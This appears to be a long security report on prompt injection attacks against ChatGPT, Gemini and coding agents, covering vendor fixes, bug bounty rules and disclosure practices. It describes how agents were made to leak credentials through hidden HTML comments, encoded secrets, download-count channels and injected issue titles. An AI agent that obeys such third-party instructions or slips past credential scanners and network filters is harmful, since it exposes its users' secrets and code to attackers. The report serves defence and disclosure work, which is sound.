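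Lockdown Mode removes the feature that ShadowLeak attacked, so it protects users largely by stopping ChatGPT from doing the task. It is optional, and OpenAI considers it unnecessary for most people, so a criminal who emails thousands of ChatGPT users can expect most of them to have left it off. Those who turned it on can suspend it for a single chat.

Even with the mode on, injected text can still make an answer wrong. In company workspaces, administrators decide which connected apps stay available, and OpenAI advises them not to let apps write anything an attacker might see. An agent that can post to a public page can leak a password without making a web request. The mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

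### Did the repairs make attacks more expensive?

A fix can make data theft harder by reducing how much data each request can carry, making the attack fail more often, or requiring the victim to do more. Gemini's fixes mostly concerned actions, so the table gives their effects instead of bandwidth.

| Repair | Data or effects | Reliability | What the victim must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT stops adding data to addresses (August 2025) | From a name and home address per request to one character | Radware reported 100% before and after | Before: ask for Deep Research on their email. After: make any request that involves Gmail |
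| Gemini blocks delayed actions (by June 2025) | More effects than before, including false memories and scheduled tasks | The old trick always failed; SafeBreach gives no rate for the new one | Before: ask about their schedule, then reply. After: ask for their notifications, then say yes |
| ChatGPT opens only public addresses (January 2026) | One choice from a prepared set of public addresses | No published measurement | Nothing, if the addresses are public; otherwise approve a warning |
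| Lockdown Mode (February 2026) | Nothing through web browsing | No published bypass | Turn the mode off, or use an app that can still send data out |

OpenAI's August repair only slowed the theft of data. According to figures from Radware, which sells protection for AI agents, ZombieAgent was as reliable as ShadowLeak. A wider range of everyday requests could also trigger it. If each page takes two seconds to open and there is no limit on how many pages a prompt can open, a criminal would get the tenant's bank details in 28 seconds instead of two, but would need more than an hour for an email of 2,000 characters. The repair therefore did little to prevent the theft of account numbers, though a criminal after contracts or medical files would need a better method.

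Google's June fix made the attack harder to develop, because Yair had to invent a new trick. With that trick, the victim's part was about as easy as before, and victims speaking to a voice assistant were more likely to give the necessary reply. A criminal would also have had more ways in, since any messaging app that shows notifications would have worked.

Both repairs went longer without a publicly reported bypass than Microsoft's fixes for the Word worm, which Måløy got past within days. Babo reported his bypass about seven or eight weeks after OpenAI's repair, and Yair reported his at least 48 days after Google's. The ChatGPT interval probably overstates the delay for criminals, who could have read about the alphabet trick in Rehberger's 2023 post and tried it on the day of the repair.

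## Bug bounty rules: which reports vendors accept, pay for and refuse

The researchers who got past the ChatGPT and Gemini fixes reported their findings to OpenAI and Google, which acted on them. Many AI companies give researchers no way to report flaws. Others accept reports but don't count certain attacks as flaws, or pay so little that few people have a reason to look for the next variant. These rules influence which flaws a company learns about before criminals find them.

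### The policies of 264 AI companies

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied how AI companies handle reports from outsiders. They took 264 different companies from product lists that Gartner, a market research firm, published for nine AI categories. For each company, they searched bounty platforms, the web, the company's own site and security.txt files, which explain how to report a flaw to a website. They found no reporting channel for 96 companies and a policy or at least a contact address for the other 168.

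Only 48 of the policies mentioned AI flaws. The researchers divided the relevant passages into 422 excerpts and sorted them by theme. To check that the themes were clear, two of them separately sorted the same 100 randomly chosen excerpts. Their agreement was 0.816 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One of them then sorted the rest.

The percentages in the study have different denominators:

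| Finding | Count | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reporting channel | 96 | 264 companies | 36% |
| Policy mentions AI flaws | 48 | 264 companies | 18% |
| Prompt injection in scope | 10 | 14 mentions in policies | 71% |
| Jailbreaks in scope | 3 | 11 mentions in policies | 27% |
| Flaws defined by their effect on security, such as access to another customer's data, in scope | 29 | 32 mentions in policies | 91% |

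The 71% is easy to misread. At most ten of the 264 companies, under 4%, have policies that explicitly accept prompt injection reports. But a company whose policy doesn't mention prompt injection may still accept a report about it. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, has patched a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run code, even though its policy doesn't mention AI flaws. Another 49 companies have no AI rules of their own but use bounty platforms whose forms have a category for such flaws.

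Products that outsiders may find harder to attack are also more likely to lack a reporting channel. Among data science platforms, 68% had no channel, compared with 8% of the companies that supply the models. Having a channel doesn't guarantee an answer either, as a researcher who reported a flaw to the makers of the coding agent Cline found.

The study is less reliable on how policies changed over time. It dates a note on prompt injection in the policy of Asana, a work management company, to March 2020 in one place and June 2020 in another. Both dates are about two years before anyone used the term, so at least one archived page probably has the wrong date.

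Piao and colleagues could compare pay at 33 programmes with public rewards for AI flaws. Twenty paid the same for AI flaws as for ordinary flaws of equal severity, nine paid more than they did for most ordinary flaws, and four paid less. None paid more for an AI flaw than its top reward for an ordinary one.

Researchers also have trouble finding the right channel. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know about the existing channels, particularly those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Recipients don't pass reports on by default, so a researcher who finds a flaw affecting several vendors has to report it to each one on a different form. An attack that works on one model often works on others, but one vendor may fix it without the others learning of it. Their form,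 also called FLARE-AI, can send one report to several vendors and coordinating bodies at once.

### What the large vendors pay for

When Piao and colleagues collected their data, up to August 2025, OpenAI sent reports of problems with its models to a separate, unpaid channel. The company argued in its policy that such problems didn't suit a bug bounty because nobody could fix them one by one.

OpenAI partly changed its position on 25 March 2026, when it opened a Safety Bug Bounty that accepts some problems that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). One category covers third-party text that hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak sensitive information or take a harmful action. The attack has to work at least half the time. The programme covers the Atlas browser, Codex and ChatGPT's connectors, among other products, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty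 Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

Google moved its AI rules into a separate programme in October 2025. heise online's *Google* reports that the programme accepts injections that the victim can't see and that change the victim's account or a connected product. Making Gemini hallucinate does not qualify. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, ask people to report harmful content through the product's feedback button instead, because that also records the model version and context, which Google's safety staff need to diagnose the problem and retrain the model.

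The table gives OpenAI's rules and rewards as of 2026 and Google's as of the launch of its programme.

| Programme | What the report must show | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety | Third-party text hijacks a victim's agent at least 50% of the time and causes harm or a leak | $7,500 |
| OpenAI, security | A security vulnerability; the top rewards are for critical ones | $30,000, or $100,000 for exceptional findings, before bonuses |
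| Google AI, changes to an account or data | A change to the victim's account or data | $20,000 in flagship products, $15,000 in standard ones |
| Google AI, data theft | Sensitive data leaves the product | $15,000 in flagship and standard products, $10,000 in others |

The Google figures come from SecurityWeek. Google's bonuses could raise a payment to $30,000, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. OpenAI's security rewards are newer. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI raised its rewards for findings of medium severity and above in November 2026, and that the middle of each range rose more than fourfold on average.

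OpenAI's staff can move a report from one programme to the other. The same injection might therefore earn at most $7,500 as a safety problem or several times that as a security vulnerability, and a researcher can't be sure in advance how OpenAI will classify it.

Piao and colleagues considered Microsoft and Anthropic to be among the nine companies most supportive of AI reports. Microsoft has a separate severity table for AI flaws and revised its AI rules more often than any other company in the study, mostly the parts on rewards. Anthropic invites reports on the safety of its models and extended its bounty to the safeguards that jailbreaks are meant to bypass, whereas most policies that mention jailbreaks exclude them. This doesn't directly help Dana, whose assistant obeys a stranger's email without anyone trying to break the model's rules.

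Payments for AI flaws have been small so far. Google paid just over $430,000 for them in the roughly two years to October 2025. That is about 2.5% of what it paid across all its programmes in 2025 alone, which was more than $17 million according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*.

### Why OpenAI asks for a 50% success rate

The 50% rule makes repairs much easier to check. Suppose an attack works half the time and the vendor's engineers apply a fix. If the fix did nothing, the chance of five failures in a row would be

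0.5⁵ ≈ 3%

so five failed attempts are already good evidence that the fix works against that payload. If the original attack worked only 2% of the time, the engineers would need 149 failures in a row for similar confidence. An automated test can make 149 attempts cheaply, so this argument is stronger for vendors that still check reports by hand.

The rule also excludes attacks that criminals could use profitably. A payload with a 10% success rate works against about 100 of every 1,000 people whose assistants read it, but a researcher who found it would have to raise that rate to 50% before the report met OpenAI's standard.

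Requiring attacks to work reliably could delay some reports. It would have delayed Radware's ShadowLeak report only briefly, because a more reliable version followed a day after the first report. A lone researcher whose attack is harder to make reliable might spend weeks on it, or give up without reporting it.

OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify a number of attempts, which matters for attacks with success rates near the threshold. In a test that requires at least five successes in ten attempts, an attack that works 40% of the time would pass about 37% of the time, and one that works 60% of the time would fail about 17% of the time.

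### Grounds for refusing a report

Piao and colleagues also recorded why vendors exclude AI problems. Some reasons concern hallucinations or rude answers, so the counts don't apply to prompt injection alone.

| Reason | Companies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrated harm | 8 | Asana excludes bugs with "no measurable security impact" |
| The model is behaving as expected | 7 | Skyscanner calls some issues "acceptable behavior from LLM models" |
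| Staff cannot reproduce it reliably | 5 | Meta |
| The risk is low | 4 | GitHub accepts it as a "security/usability trade-off" |
| Nobody can patch it | 2 | OpenAI, before the 2026 programme |

Google refuses most jailbreak reports because jailbreaks affect only the session of the person who carries them out, and because preventing them completely may be impossible. The first reason is sound, since no criminal gains anything if Dana persuades her own assistant to write something rude. But that reason doesn't apply to the boiler quotation, where the attacker and the victim are different people.

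The second reason, that the whole class is unfixable, does apply to prompt injection, but it would also justify refusing reports about phishing. Nobody can fully prevent phishing, yet a vendor can still stop a particular email from emptying a mailbox. A vendor that refuses a prompt injection report for this reason misses the chance to close the attack route in that report.

GitHub's trade-off is easier to defend. A coding agent that asks permission before every command is safer but slower, and many developers would turn the requests off. Still, by calling the risk acceptable, GitHub leaves users to watch for attacks. Microsoft also relied on users when it advised customers to review what Copilot for Word writes, even though the worm's text was invisible on the page.

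Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which governed AI reports before the 2025 programme, made the argument more generally, stating that abuse risks often come with a feature, so the company may keep the feature and limit how far anyone can exploit it at scale. Under these rules, Google also paid nothing for problems it already knew about. That is normal for a bug bounty, but it matters more when the known problem could be a whole class of vulnerabilities instead of one coding mistake.

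### The Month of AI Bugs

Written rules don't show how quickly a vendor acts. Rehberger's *Month of AI Bugs* series provided a rough test in August 2025. He published nearly a flaw a day on Embrace The Red, many of them in coding agents, and vendors' responses varied widely.

Anthropic fixed a leak in Claude Code about two months before Rehberger described it, and Cursor fixed a leak through automatically drawn diagrams a few days before his post. In GitHub Copilot, an injection could change the agent's settings so that it ran commands without asking. Microsoft released a fix on the day of publication, about six weeks after the report.

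Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, acknowledged Rehberger's reports in April. More than 120 days later, he had still heard of no fix and published his findings. Windsurf, another coding tool, acknowledged a report at the end of May but didn't answer his later questions.

Three of these five products had a fix by the day of publication. Rehberger chose what to test and when to publish, so this isn't an industry-wide estimate. It shows that his usual deadline put pressure on vendors but didn't force them to act.

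Vendors have paid the researcher Aonan Guan for reports of prompt injection without publicly warning users, and a fix is less useful to customers who never hear about it.

### What the rules encourage researchers to do

Piao and colleagues leave open, for later research, how different rules change what people report. The effects described here are inferences from the rules and the cases so far.

Rewards based on impact favour complete attacks. Suppose that in early 2025 a researcher had noticed only that a preview service in Teams would fetch any outside address. Under an impact rule, the report would probably have earned nothing, because the researcher could not have shown any stolen data. Yet it would have let Microsoft fix one of the weaknesses EchoLeak used before Aim Labs built the working attack.

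Reports of complete attacks probably also lead vendors to fix the channel through which data leaves. A vendor can stop an attack by breaking any one of its steps, and blocking that channel is often the easiest. OpenAI's safety programme also encourages channel fixes. It reserves its highest reward for reports with clear recommended steps or mitigations, and for problems outside its listed categories it looks for discrete steps that would fix them. A researcher can easily recommend that ChatGPT stop opening a certain kind of address, but nobody can recommend a discrete step that makes a language model separate instructions from data.

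If vendors paid for single weaknesses, they would receive many more reports, most about weaknesses that no attacker could use. They might limit the number by paying a small fixed amount for defined types of weakness, such as a permitted domain that forwards data. If Microsoft had paid even $500 for such a finding after EchoLeak, somebody might have reported Bing's image search before Varonis and Cato used it.

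Paying only for the first report encourages researchers to report quickly, which shortens the exposure window, but it also makes the search less attractive as duplicates become more common. If five people find the same flaw and each is equally likely to be first, a $7,500 reward is worth an average of $1,500 to each of them. Vendors could still use the unpaid duplicates to decide what to fix first, because a flaw that several researchers find may also be one that criminals are likely to find.

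A duplicate rule could do the most damage when vendors apply it to variants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher needs 100 hours to develop a new attack on Dana's assistant and has a 40% chance of earning $7,500. The expected reward is $3,000, or $30 an hour. Testing the vendor's fix takes ten hours and has a 30% chance of producing a variant. The researcher earns nothing for that work if the vendor treats the variant as part of a known flaw, but if the vendor pays $1,000 for it, the expected reward is $300, which is also $30 an hour.

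The vendor could therefore make retesting as attractive as new research for less than a seventh of the original reward. It would learn within days whether its fix blocked other wordings of the attack. Måløy retested for Microsoft twice, and his variant worked both times.

Low rewards probably matter less to security companies. Radware, Varonis, Cato and SafeBreach all sell security products, and a new, named attack on ChatGPT or Copilot brings them publicity worth more than $7,500. Someone who spends a week confirming that an old fix still works gets little publicity, so bounties may have the most influence on that kind of work.

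Pogorelec reports that OpenAI now plans short campaigns in its security programme, with separate bonuses for people who test newly launched features. New features opened at least one of the later routes out of Microsoft 365 Copilot for attackers, and a campaign at launch could shorten the time a flaw is exposed before anyone reports it.

### AI-written reports and the queue

In 2026 many programmes received more reports than their staff could check. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* says that submissions to Bugcrowd, the platform that hosts OpenAI's bounties, more than quadrupled during three weeks in March. Most were false alarms or poor AI-written findings. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had suspended their paid bounty in January, and the software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April.

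Google tightened the rules of its open-source bug bounty in March, then partly closed it on 1 October, when it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities. Its Cloud programme may still accept some of these reports. Google made the change because it was receiving a growing number of automated submissions and the "vast majority" were invalid, according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026). It promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

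Some of the bad reports contained made-up explanations of how to trigger a bug, writes Keverenge (2026) in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*. Others described real coding mistakes in places that no attacker could reach. These take longer to reject because an engineer has to understand the surrounding code first.

AI has also made real discoveries faster. Keverenge reports that one of Google's AI agents found more than 500 flaws of a common type in the company's web applications. GrapheneOS, a project that develops a more secure version of Android, says the number of AI-found flaws has left Google "completely overwhelmed" and is affecting how it handles Android fixes. If GrapheneOS is right, a large number of valid reports can slow repairs.

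A programme can receive more valid reports and confirm fewer. In a simple example with invented numbers, a team can check 40 reports a day, in the order they arrive.

| Situation | Reports a day | Valid reports a day | Valid reports confirmed a day | Wait for a new report after 20 working days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the flood | 30 | 6 | 6 | Under a day |
| AI-written reports arrive | 120 | 9 | 3 | 40 working days |
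| A test first removes 80% of invalid reports | 31 reach the team | 9 | 9 | Under a day |

In the second row, AI has helped people find 50% more real flaws, but the team confirms half as many as before. The backlog grows by 80 reports a day and reaches 1,600 after 20 working days. A researcher who then reports the picture flaw in Dana's assistant waits eight weeks before anyone reads the report, and a criminal who knows about the flaw can exploit it during that time.

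The last two rows differ by a test that a computer can run. Prompt injection suits such a test better than many ordinary flaws do. The vendor can put a made-up password in a test mailbox, run the reported attack and check whether the password reaches an outside server, which it won't if the attack is invented. The test needs several runs because a single run would wrongly reject half of the attacks that work 50% of the time, while five runs would reject only about 3% of them.

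OpenAI already uses its models to find and reproduce vulnerabilities and test fixes in its Defense Factory project. It also pays more for high-quality reports. OpenAI says a reliable demonstration helps engineers isolate the bug and see when an attacker can exploit it. Google similarly asks for short reports of Android and Chrome flaws with a working demonstration, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*.

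Google lowered some rewards for single bugs in Android and Chrome, although it expected to pay more in total in 2026. Google still offers up to $250,000 for a complete chain of exploits against Chrome, SecurityWeek reports. OpenAI, by contrast, raised its security rewards at every level from medium upwards. GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private programme (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

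Most of this evidence concerns ordinary code. It doesn't show that false reports have delayed a repair to an AI assistant, but the same staff often handle reports about both ordinary code and AI assistants. Restricting a programme to researchers with a good record would shorten the queue, but it could shut out a newcomer who has found a real attack. Such a rule might have excluded Måløy, who is a data scientist rather than an established bug hunter.

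## Comment and Control: paid reports without public warnings

A company can pay a bug bounty and fix the flaw without telling the customers who have to install the fix. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan and his colleagues reported the same kind of attack on three coding agents to Anthropic, Google and GitHub. All three paid for the reports, but according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*, none published an advisory or assigned a CVE.

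### Stealing credentials inside GitHub

GitHub, a Microsoft company, hosts software projects in repositories. On most public projects, anyone can open an issue to report a problem or a pull request to propose a change to the code. The GitHub Actions service can then automatically start a job, such as having an AI agent review the change or sort the issue.

*GitInject* (2026) explains why these agents meet all three conditions of Willison's lethal trifecta. They read text from strangers, hold a token that gives access to the repository, and can post comments. They can also run commands on the machine running the job, which often holds other secrets, such as the API key that lets the agent use its AI model at the project's expense.

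Guan called his attack Comment and Control, after the command-and-control servers that criminals use to direct infected computers, though his attack needs no such server. He explains in a post of 15 April 2026, reprinted as ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft Claude Code Gemini Cli Github* (2026), that the attacker writes instructions on GitHub, the agent follows them, and the stolen credentials come back as a comment or file there.

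Guan's first target was Claude Code Security Review, Anthropic's tool for finding vulnerabilities in pull requests. The tool copied the pull request's title into the model's prompt, put no limit on the commands the model could run and gave it access to every secret in its environment. Guan wrote a title that made the agent look up the credentials and publish them in a comment as a "security finding". The credentials also appeared in the job's log, which few people read.

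Guan then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to attack Google's Gemini CLI Action, which answers issues. They added a passage disguised as trusted content to an issue, and Gemini posted its own API key in a public comment.

GitHub's Copilot Agent was better protected. GitHub removed credentials from the environment where the agent ran commands, scanned the agent's work for credentials before publishing it, and restricted its network connections. Guan got past all three protections. The programs that started the agent's commands still held the credentials, and the commands could read them there. The scanner recognised credentials by their first few characters, so it missed encoded ones. The network filter had to allow connections to GitHub, where the agent delivers its work, so Guan had Copilot put the encoded credentials in a file and submit it as a pull request.

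The Copilot attack needed a person to assign the attacker's issue to the agent. But the instructions were in an HTML comment, which GitHub doesn't display, so that person saw only a harmless request.

### What the vendors did with the reports

Black & White Path, in *Prompt Injection Threat*, gives the dates of the reports and rewards.

| Agent | Reported | First known response | Repair | Reward |
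|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | 17 Oct 2025 | Anthropic asked whether the attack could also steal GitHub tokens | Blocked one command and added security advice to the documentation | $100, 25 Nov 2025 |
| Gemini CLI Action | 29 Oct 2025 | Google accepted the report | Added warnings to the model's standing instructions | $1,337, 20 Jan 2026 |
| Copilot Agent | 8 Feb 2026 | GitHub closed the report as a known issue that it could not reproduce | Not described | $500, 4 Mar 2026 |

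Anthropic rated the flaw critical (9.4 out of 10) but told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Anthropic blocked ps, the command he had used to list running programs, but Guan points out that another standard command reads the same information. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that he didn't attempt a full bypass after the fix. Nobody has therefore measured how long the fix would have delayed an attacker.

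Both companies had in effect made payload fixes. Google's fix left the agent with the same tools as before. Anthropic's removed permission for only one of many commands, so an attacker could rewrite the payload to use another.

GitHub reopened the Copilot report after Guan showed, from Copilot's own code, that GitHub had built a filter to prevent this leak. Black & White Path writes that GitHub deployed a fix on 4 March. GitHub was less definite in its reply to Guan, calling the leak a "previously identified architectural limitation" and saying the company was exploring ways to restrict it further.

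### A team that stays on an old version

Suppose the company that makes Dana's email program uses Anthropic's review tool. Its developers have pinned the tool, so their workflow always runs the version from 10 October 2025. Pinning is a sensible precaution, because an attacker who takes over a tool's repository could send malicious code to everyone who runs the latest version.

Anthropic releases its fix on 25 November, but the company's workflow keeps running the October version. The company's vulnerability scanner checks software against a database of vulnerable versions. The database has no entry for this flaw, so the scanner raises no alert. Company policy requires staff to fix a critical flaw within 14 days of a warning, so without one they have no deadline. If an auditor later asks which known flaws affected the company's tools, this one won't be in the records. The developers' first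 chance to learn about the flaw is by reading Guan's post, 141 days after the fix.

If Anthropic had run the tool on its own servers, the same repair would have protected the company on 25 November. GitHub runs Copilot Agent itself, so its customers don't have to install a fix. A warning would still help them, because a stolen API key usually works until its owner replaces it. Guan advises them to check issues they previously assigned to Copilot for hidden comments, but customers who haven't been warned won't know to do this.

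Most users of the Anthropic tool were probably better off than this company. The sample workflow in Anthropic's *claude-code-security-review* follows the newest code, so teams that copied it received the fix automatically. Even this company, which had pinned its version, missed little protection, because the fix blocked only one command. It lost more by missing the new advice to review only trusted pull requests and require a maintainer's approval before a workflow runs for any outside contributor. Developers who installed the tool months earlier have little reason to reread its instructions.

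### The vendor's flaw and the customer's settings

Anthropic chose to copy the pull request's title into the prompt and to leave the agent's commands unrestricted, but customers decide whether a stranger's pull request can start a job with access to secrets. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from pull requests that come from forks, the separate copies of a repository in which outsiders usually work. Anthropic's sample workflow keeps this default, so an outsider should not be able to steal an API key through a pull request. Some projects were exposed because they use a different trigger that does provide secrets.

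The attack on Claude therefore required both a flaw in the tool and an unsafe setting by the customer. Either Anthropic or the customer could have prevented it, but of the two, only Anthropic knew about both problems from October. Anthropic tells Claude Code users in its documentation that the agent has only the permissions they grant and that they are responsible for reviewing commands before approving them. That is reasonable for a developer at a keyboard, but an automated job has nobody present to review commands.

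Customers also tend to keep the default settings. In August 2026 Elad Meged of Novee Security presented attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex at the Black Hat security conference. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Meged stole secrets from the vendors' own repositories, which used the default configurations. A small team can hardly be blamed for copying those settings if the vendors' own engineers didn't notice the danger.

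Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories, according to ThreatCluster's *Vulnerabilities in AI Coding Tools Expose GitHub Secrets to Attackers* (2026). Anthropic and Google patched their agents. Codex received no product update, and its users had to change their workflows instead, so a scanner that looks for outdated versions would not detect the problem.

### Gemini CLI: an allowlist that allowed everything

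Guan advises customers to give an agent an allowlist, a short list of permitted commands, instead of blocking dangerous commands one by one. Google already recommended a strict allowlist for workflows that sort issues from the public. But Gemini CLI ignored the details of the allowlist in its "yolo" mode, in which the agent acts without asking for approval, so a team that meant to permit only one harmless command had permitted every command.

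Google disclosed this on 24 April 2026, nine days after Guan's post, in an advisory that OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) reproduces. The advisory also covers a second flaw. When Gemini CLI ran without a user present, it automatically trusted its working folder, so a stranger's pull request could include a settings file that made the machine run the stranger's code, without the model having to obey an instruction. Google scored the two flaws together at 10 out of 10 and credited Meged and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security.

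From version 0.39.1, Gemini CLI enforces the allowlist in yolo mode and no longer trusts a folder unless the customer tells it to. Restricting permissions is a much stronger fix than the extra warnings Google had added after Guan's report, because an attacker can't add a command to the list by rewording an issue. The customer still has to choose the list carefully, since a permitted command could be dangerous.

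Google also warned that the fix would stop some existing workflows from working, a few without an error message. Teams that handle only trusted material can restore theirs by changing one setting, while those that handle material from strangers should harden the workflow first. A developer in a hurry could skip the hardening, and the workflow would run just as well.

The GitHub version of the tool runs the latest Gemini CLI by default, so most users received the new code automatically. Google told teams that had pinned an older version to upgrade and check their settings, but Anthropic never gave Dana's supplier a similar notice.

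MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), the official record of CVE-2026-12537, appeared on 24 June, 61 days after the advisory. Scanners that use GitHub's advisory database could have raised an alert in April, but those that rely on CVE numbers couldn't have done so until the record appeared. Five days after that, the UAE Cyber Security Council's *Critical Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in Google Gemini CLI* (2026) passed the warning on to organisations in the Emirates, which suggests that a CVE helps a warning reach people who don't follow a vendor's announcements.

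The record describes only the malicious settings file. A security team that read the record but not the advisory would learn that it had to upgrade. It would not learn that its allowlist had offered no protection against prompt injection.

### Claude Code: counting downloads

CVE-2026-54316 affected Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, which could fetch any page on huggingface.co, a site where anyone can publish AI models, without asking the user. MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026) explains how data could leak through Hugging Face's count of each file's downloads. An attacker could publish a set of files, inject instructions that made Claude Code download some of them, and read the stolen data from the counts. Each request was harmless by itself, but the choice of files encoded the data, as the choice of web addresses did in ZombieAgent.

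The approval for Hugging Face overrode a customer's own list of permitted tools. Allowlists had now failed in two vendors' products because of mistakes in the code that enforced them. SecurityWeek reports another case, in which Guan found a way past Claude Code's network filter. An invisible character in an address made the filter treat the address as a permitted site, while the operating system connected to the attacker's server. The flaw was present from 20 October 2025 until a release in April 2026. Like the consent bug in Amazon's toolkit, these were ordinary programming errors that a vendor can fix permanently.

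GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's notice. Users with automatic updates already had the fix, and Anthropic told everyone else to upgrade to version 2.1.163. The flaw went back to version 0.2.54. Security companies could then write automatic checks for the flaw, and Wiz's *CVE-2026-54316* lists detections from Qualys and Tenable, two makers of vulnerability scanners. A team that had pinned its version would have received the alert that was missing in November.

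According to SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues*, the Novee researchers first used a GitHub issue to run code and steal credentials through Claude Code, and later found the Hugging Face route. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* says that Anthropic released several patches during this process before assigning the CVE. The CVE record covers only the Hugging Face route, so customers can't tell from it what the earlier patches fixed.

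### GitLost

In July 2026, researchers at Noma Security made a GitHub agent leak private code. The agent was part of GitHub Agentic Workflows, a new feature that lets customers write automated tasks in ordinary language for an AI agent to carry out. An attacker only had to post one issue in an organisation's public repository, according to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026). The agent then read one of the organisation's private repositories and published its contents in a comment. *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos* reports that the attacker needed no stolen credentials or coding skill.

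The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that Noma says code can't fix the flaw, and that GitHub hadn't documented it when the research came out. Noma is right that code can't fix the model's tendency to obey instructions in an issue. But GitHub could write software that removes an agent's access to private repositories whenever a stranger's issue starts the job. This would apply the rule David C cites, under which a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. It would also break some workflows, such as those that answer public questions by consulting internal code. Until GitHub does this, organisations have to keep agents that read public issues out of private repositories themselves, and they can do so only if they know about the problem.

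### Did practice improve?

| Finding | Notice from the vendor | Kind of fix | What customers have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment and Control (three agents) | No advisory or CVE | Payload for Claude and Gemini; not described for Copilot | Limit tools and secrets |
| CVE-2026-12537, Gemini CLI | Advisory in April 2026, CVE in June | Permission | Review settings; upgrade if pinned |
| CVE-2026-54316, Claude Code | Advisory and CVE in June 2026 | Channel | Upgrade if updating by hand |
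| Meged's attack on Codex | Not described | No product update | Change the workflow |
| GitLost | No documentation at publication | None | Separate public issues from private code |

Google's practice clearly improved between January and April, from an unannounced prompt change to a permission fix with a public advisory. Anthropic went from blocking one command to closing a channel and assigning a CVE. It has also hired Lindsey Cerkovnik to lead its vulnerability disclosure work. GitHub has shown no similar change, but there is only one later case to judge it by.

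The two flaws with CVEs were both coding mistakes fixed in a numbered release, so they suited the usual advisory, which is an instruction to upgrade. Customers got less warning when the remedy was a change of settings, as with Codex and GitLost. They most need a warning in those cases, because no automatic update can protect them.

### The case for saying nothing

A vendor might stay silent because a warning also informs criminals. Let u be the share of exposed teams that stay exposed after a warning, and m the factor by which the warning raises the risk of attack for each of them. If the other teams protect themselves at once, the warning reduces total harm when

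u × m < 1

If 30% of teams fail to act on a warning, it does more good than harm unless it makes an attack on each of those teams more than 3.3 times as likely. If 80% fail to act, the warning does more harm than good once it raises that likelihood by more than a quarter. An advisory with a CVE reduces the share of teams that fail to act, because it sets off alerts and deadlines, and it can leave out the details that would raise the likelihood of attack the most.

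Guan's post raised m on 15 April regardless of what the vendors did. After that, the vendors' silence hid little from criminals and left more customers exposed than necessary. The case for secrecy was stronger before that date, but criminals could well have found the flaw themselves. Microsoft's threat researchers and Novee also discovered that Claude Code could expose secrets on GitHub, and Google's advisory and CVE record for Gemini CLI together credit three people.

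A public warning can be worthwhile even when a flaw affects few customers, because a single project can have millions of users. An attacker who steals the right credentials can send them malicious code, as happened with the coding agent Cline. GitHub's default does protect many projects from the Claude attack, and 100 repositories is a tiny share of those on GitHub. But when few projects are exposed, a warning is also less of a burden, since most readers only need to check their settings.

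Another reason, The Next Web suggests, is that prompt injection sits in a "grey zone" where the industry has no established rules for disclosure. An advisory for a partial fix would mislead customers if it implied that upgrading made them safe. Google's April advisory avoids this by listing both the fixed versions and the settings customers still have to check.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, its policy for flaws it finds in other companies' software, provides for disclosure after 90 days, with new timelines from January 2027. The policy doesn't cover flaws in Anthropic's own products. If the same 90 days had applied to Guan's report, customers would have had a public warning by 15 January 2026, three months before his post.

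## Cline: an attacker copied a researcher's test

There is no public evidence that anyone has used the flaws described so far against real targets, but someone did exploit a flaw in the coding agent Cline. On 17 February 2026, an attacker used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline, 47 days after the security researcher Adnan Khan privately reported the flaw that exposed the credential. The attacker probably learned the method from Khan's tests, which anyone could see on GitHub while he waited for a reply.

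### From an issue title to the publishing credentials

On 21 December 2025 Cline's maintainers added an AI agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Code, that read each new issue on the project's GitHub page and wrote a first response. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) explains that anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening an issue. The workflow copied the issue's title into the model's prompt, and the agent could run any command, so a stranger could write a title that made the agent download and run a program. Khan tried this on a copy of the project, and Claude followed the title's instructions every time.

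The entry point resembled those in Comment and Control, but this agent had access to little worth stealing. It could read the code and edit issues, and the only secret it could access directly was the Claude API key. Separate jobs held the credentials for publishing Cline and released a test version every night at about 2 am UTC.

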